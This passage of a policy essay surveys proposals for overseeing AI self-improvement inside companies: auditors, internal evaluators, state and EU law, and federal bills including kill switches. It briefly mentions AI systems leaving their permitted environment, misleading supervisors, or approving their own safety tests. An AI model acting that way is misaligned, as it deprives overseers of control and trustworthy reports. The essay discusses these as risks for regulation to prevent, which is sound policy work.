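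Evaluators who work inside a company could see changes before they take effect. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this commitment. These pledges could solve much of the problem of knowledge and speed, but access doesn't give evaluators a veto. They also need to know whether the company can remove them for findings it dislikes, and whom they may tell about a danger.

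Ball proposes something similar to financial auditing. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he asks readers to imagine that the law required Walmart to disclose its finances but there were no auditors. The public would have the figures but no reason to trust them. He thinks the same problem exists with AI companies, because they must publish safety policies but nobody checks that they follow them.

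Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's new AI law. Ball took no position on the accusation but pointed out that no trusted institution could resolve it, so people argued about it online.

Ball wants private bodies, ideally under federal supervision, to verify that companies do what they say. A law could require this, or an insurer could make it a condition of covering an AI company. He warns that the industry could capture its auditors, the cost could keep new companies out of the market, and the process could become a box-ticking exercise. He also discloses that he advises organisations in this field and has a small stake in one of them.

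An auditor of this kind checks whether a company follows its own policy. If the policy lets an AI system approve its own safety test, the company could still pass the audit.

### Can policymakers write good standards?

Ball doubts that officials could design effective technical standards for AI development, and thinks an attempt would probably make safety worse. AI is changing quickly, and advanced AI will change which standards are possible and desirable. For now, he prefers to let the companies decide the details and have others verify their claims. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, has argued more bluntly that Congress is less qualified than the people building the technology.

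A law may not have to specify technical details. A legal commentary in the National Law Review suggests that regulators identify outcomes that must not occur, such as an AI system leaving its permitted environment or misleading its supervisors, and let each company show how it prevents them. It also recommends documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, and a named senior person with the authority to pause the system. Financial firms already have to name the people who supervise their automated systems, and can't escape liability by blaming the software.

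Legislators understand rules about authority better than they understand AI evaluation. A law could, for example, prohibit any AI system from putting its own safety test into use without a named person's approval. Officials would not have to know how the test works, and the rule would stay relevant even if testing methods changed every month.

Such a rule could still fail in the way Conitzer describes if the named person signs whatever the AI recommends. Checking for this takes some technical knowledge, so a regulator could hire experts to submit faulty tests and count how many the person approves, much as airports test their security staff with fake weapons.

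In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues share some of Ball's worry. They are not sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They propose preparing now by giving the government more information and expertise, and by agreeing on thresholds at which automated research would become too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

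This would avoid fixing technical rules too early, but someone still has to set the thresholds and measure whether a company has crossed them. Most of the data needed for this doesn't currently exist outside the companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated, or how much AI-generated ideas improve their models.

### Which rules reach inside the companies?

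A rule that applies only when a company releases a model may miss self-improvement, because the company can run the whole process before release. Bengio and colleagues note that developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight. They want researchers to develop secure ways for outside authorities to monitor this use.

Ball explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document their assessment of catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally, and any measures they take against those risks. The laws let the companies choose their own safeguards and have no mechanism for proactively checking that the companies follow their plans.

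On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord could cover internal self-improvement, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes Trump as expecting the companies to be "policing each other".

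The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. But most of the Act's duties for companies that develop these models depend on placing a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. A company that kept a self-improving system entirely in-house might avoid those duties.

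Members of Congress proposed several federal bills in 2026 that would go further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This division of powers is close to the one in the worked case, since the company would propose and approve, licensed outsiders would check, and the government could stop the work.

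Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only provide for collecting information. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Those estimates would help show whether people are still making the decisions, but companies could decline to take part.

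Representative Ro Khanna has announced the strictest of these proposals on self-improvement. According to Common Dreams, his bill would temporarily ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, until the government creates safeguards. Independent auditors inside every leading AI company would report directly to a new federal agency, so a company would find them harder to ignore than evaluators it had invited.

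| Measure | Status | Does it cover internal self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, through reporting on risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Possibly, through company controls and audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Mostly no, unless the company also puts the model on the market |
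| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Mostly no; private bodies would certify models and applications |
| Frontier Act | Federal bill | Yes, including a power to suspend development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill | Partly, by requiring companies to be able to shut advanced systems down |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal bill | Yes, but only through voluntary reporting |
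| Khanna's proposal | Announced in September 2026 | Yes, through a temporary ban and resident auditors |

The November 2026 elections made federal legislation more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will have to start again in January.

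Even with these majorities, supporters of binding rules face a likely presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that overriding it would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to get without weakening the rules considerably. He sees signs that three narrower measures might reach that level of support: whistleblower protections, mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress, and kill switches. The first two would help outsiders learn more about what happens inside the companies. A kill switch would allow a system to be stopped, but the law would also have to specify who may use it.
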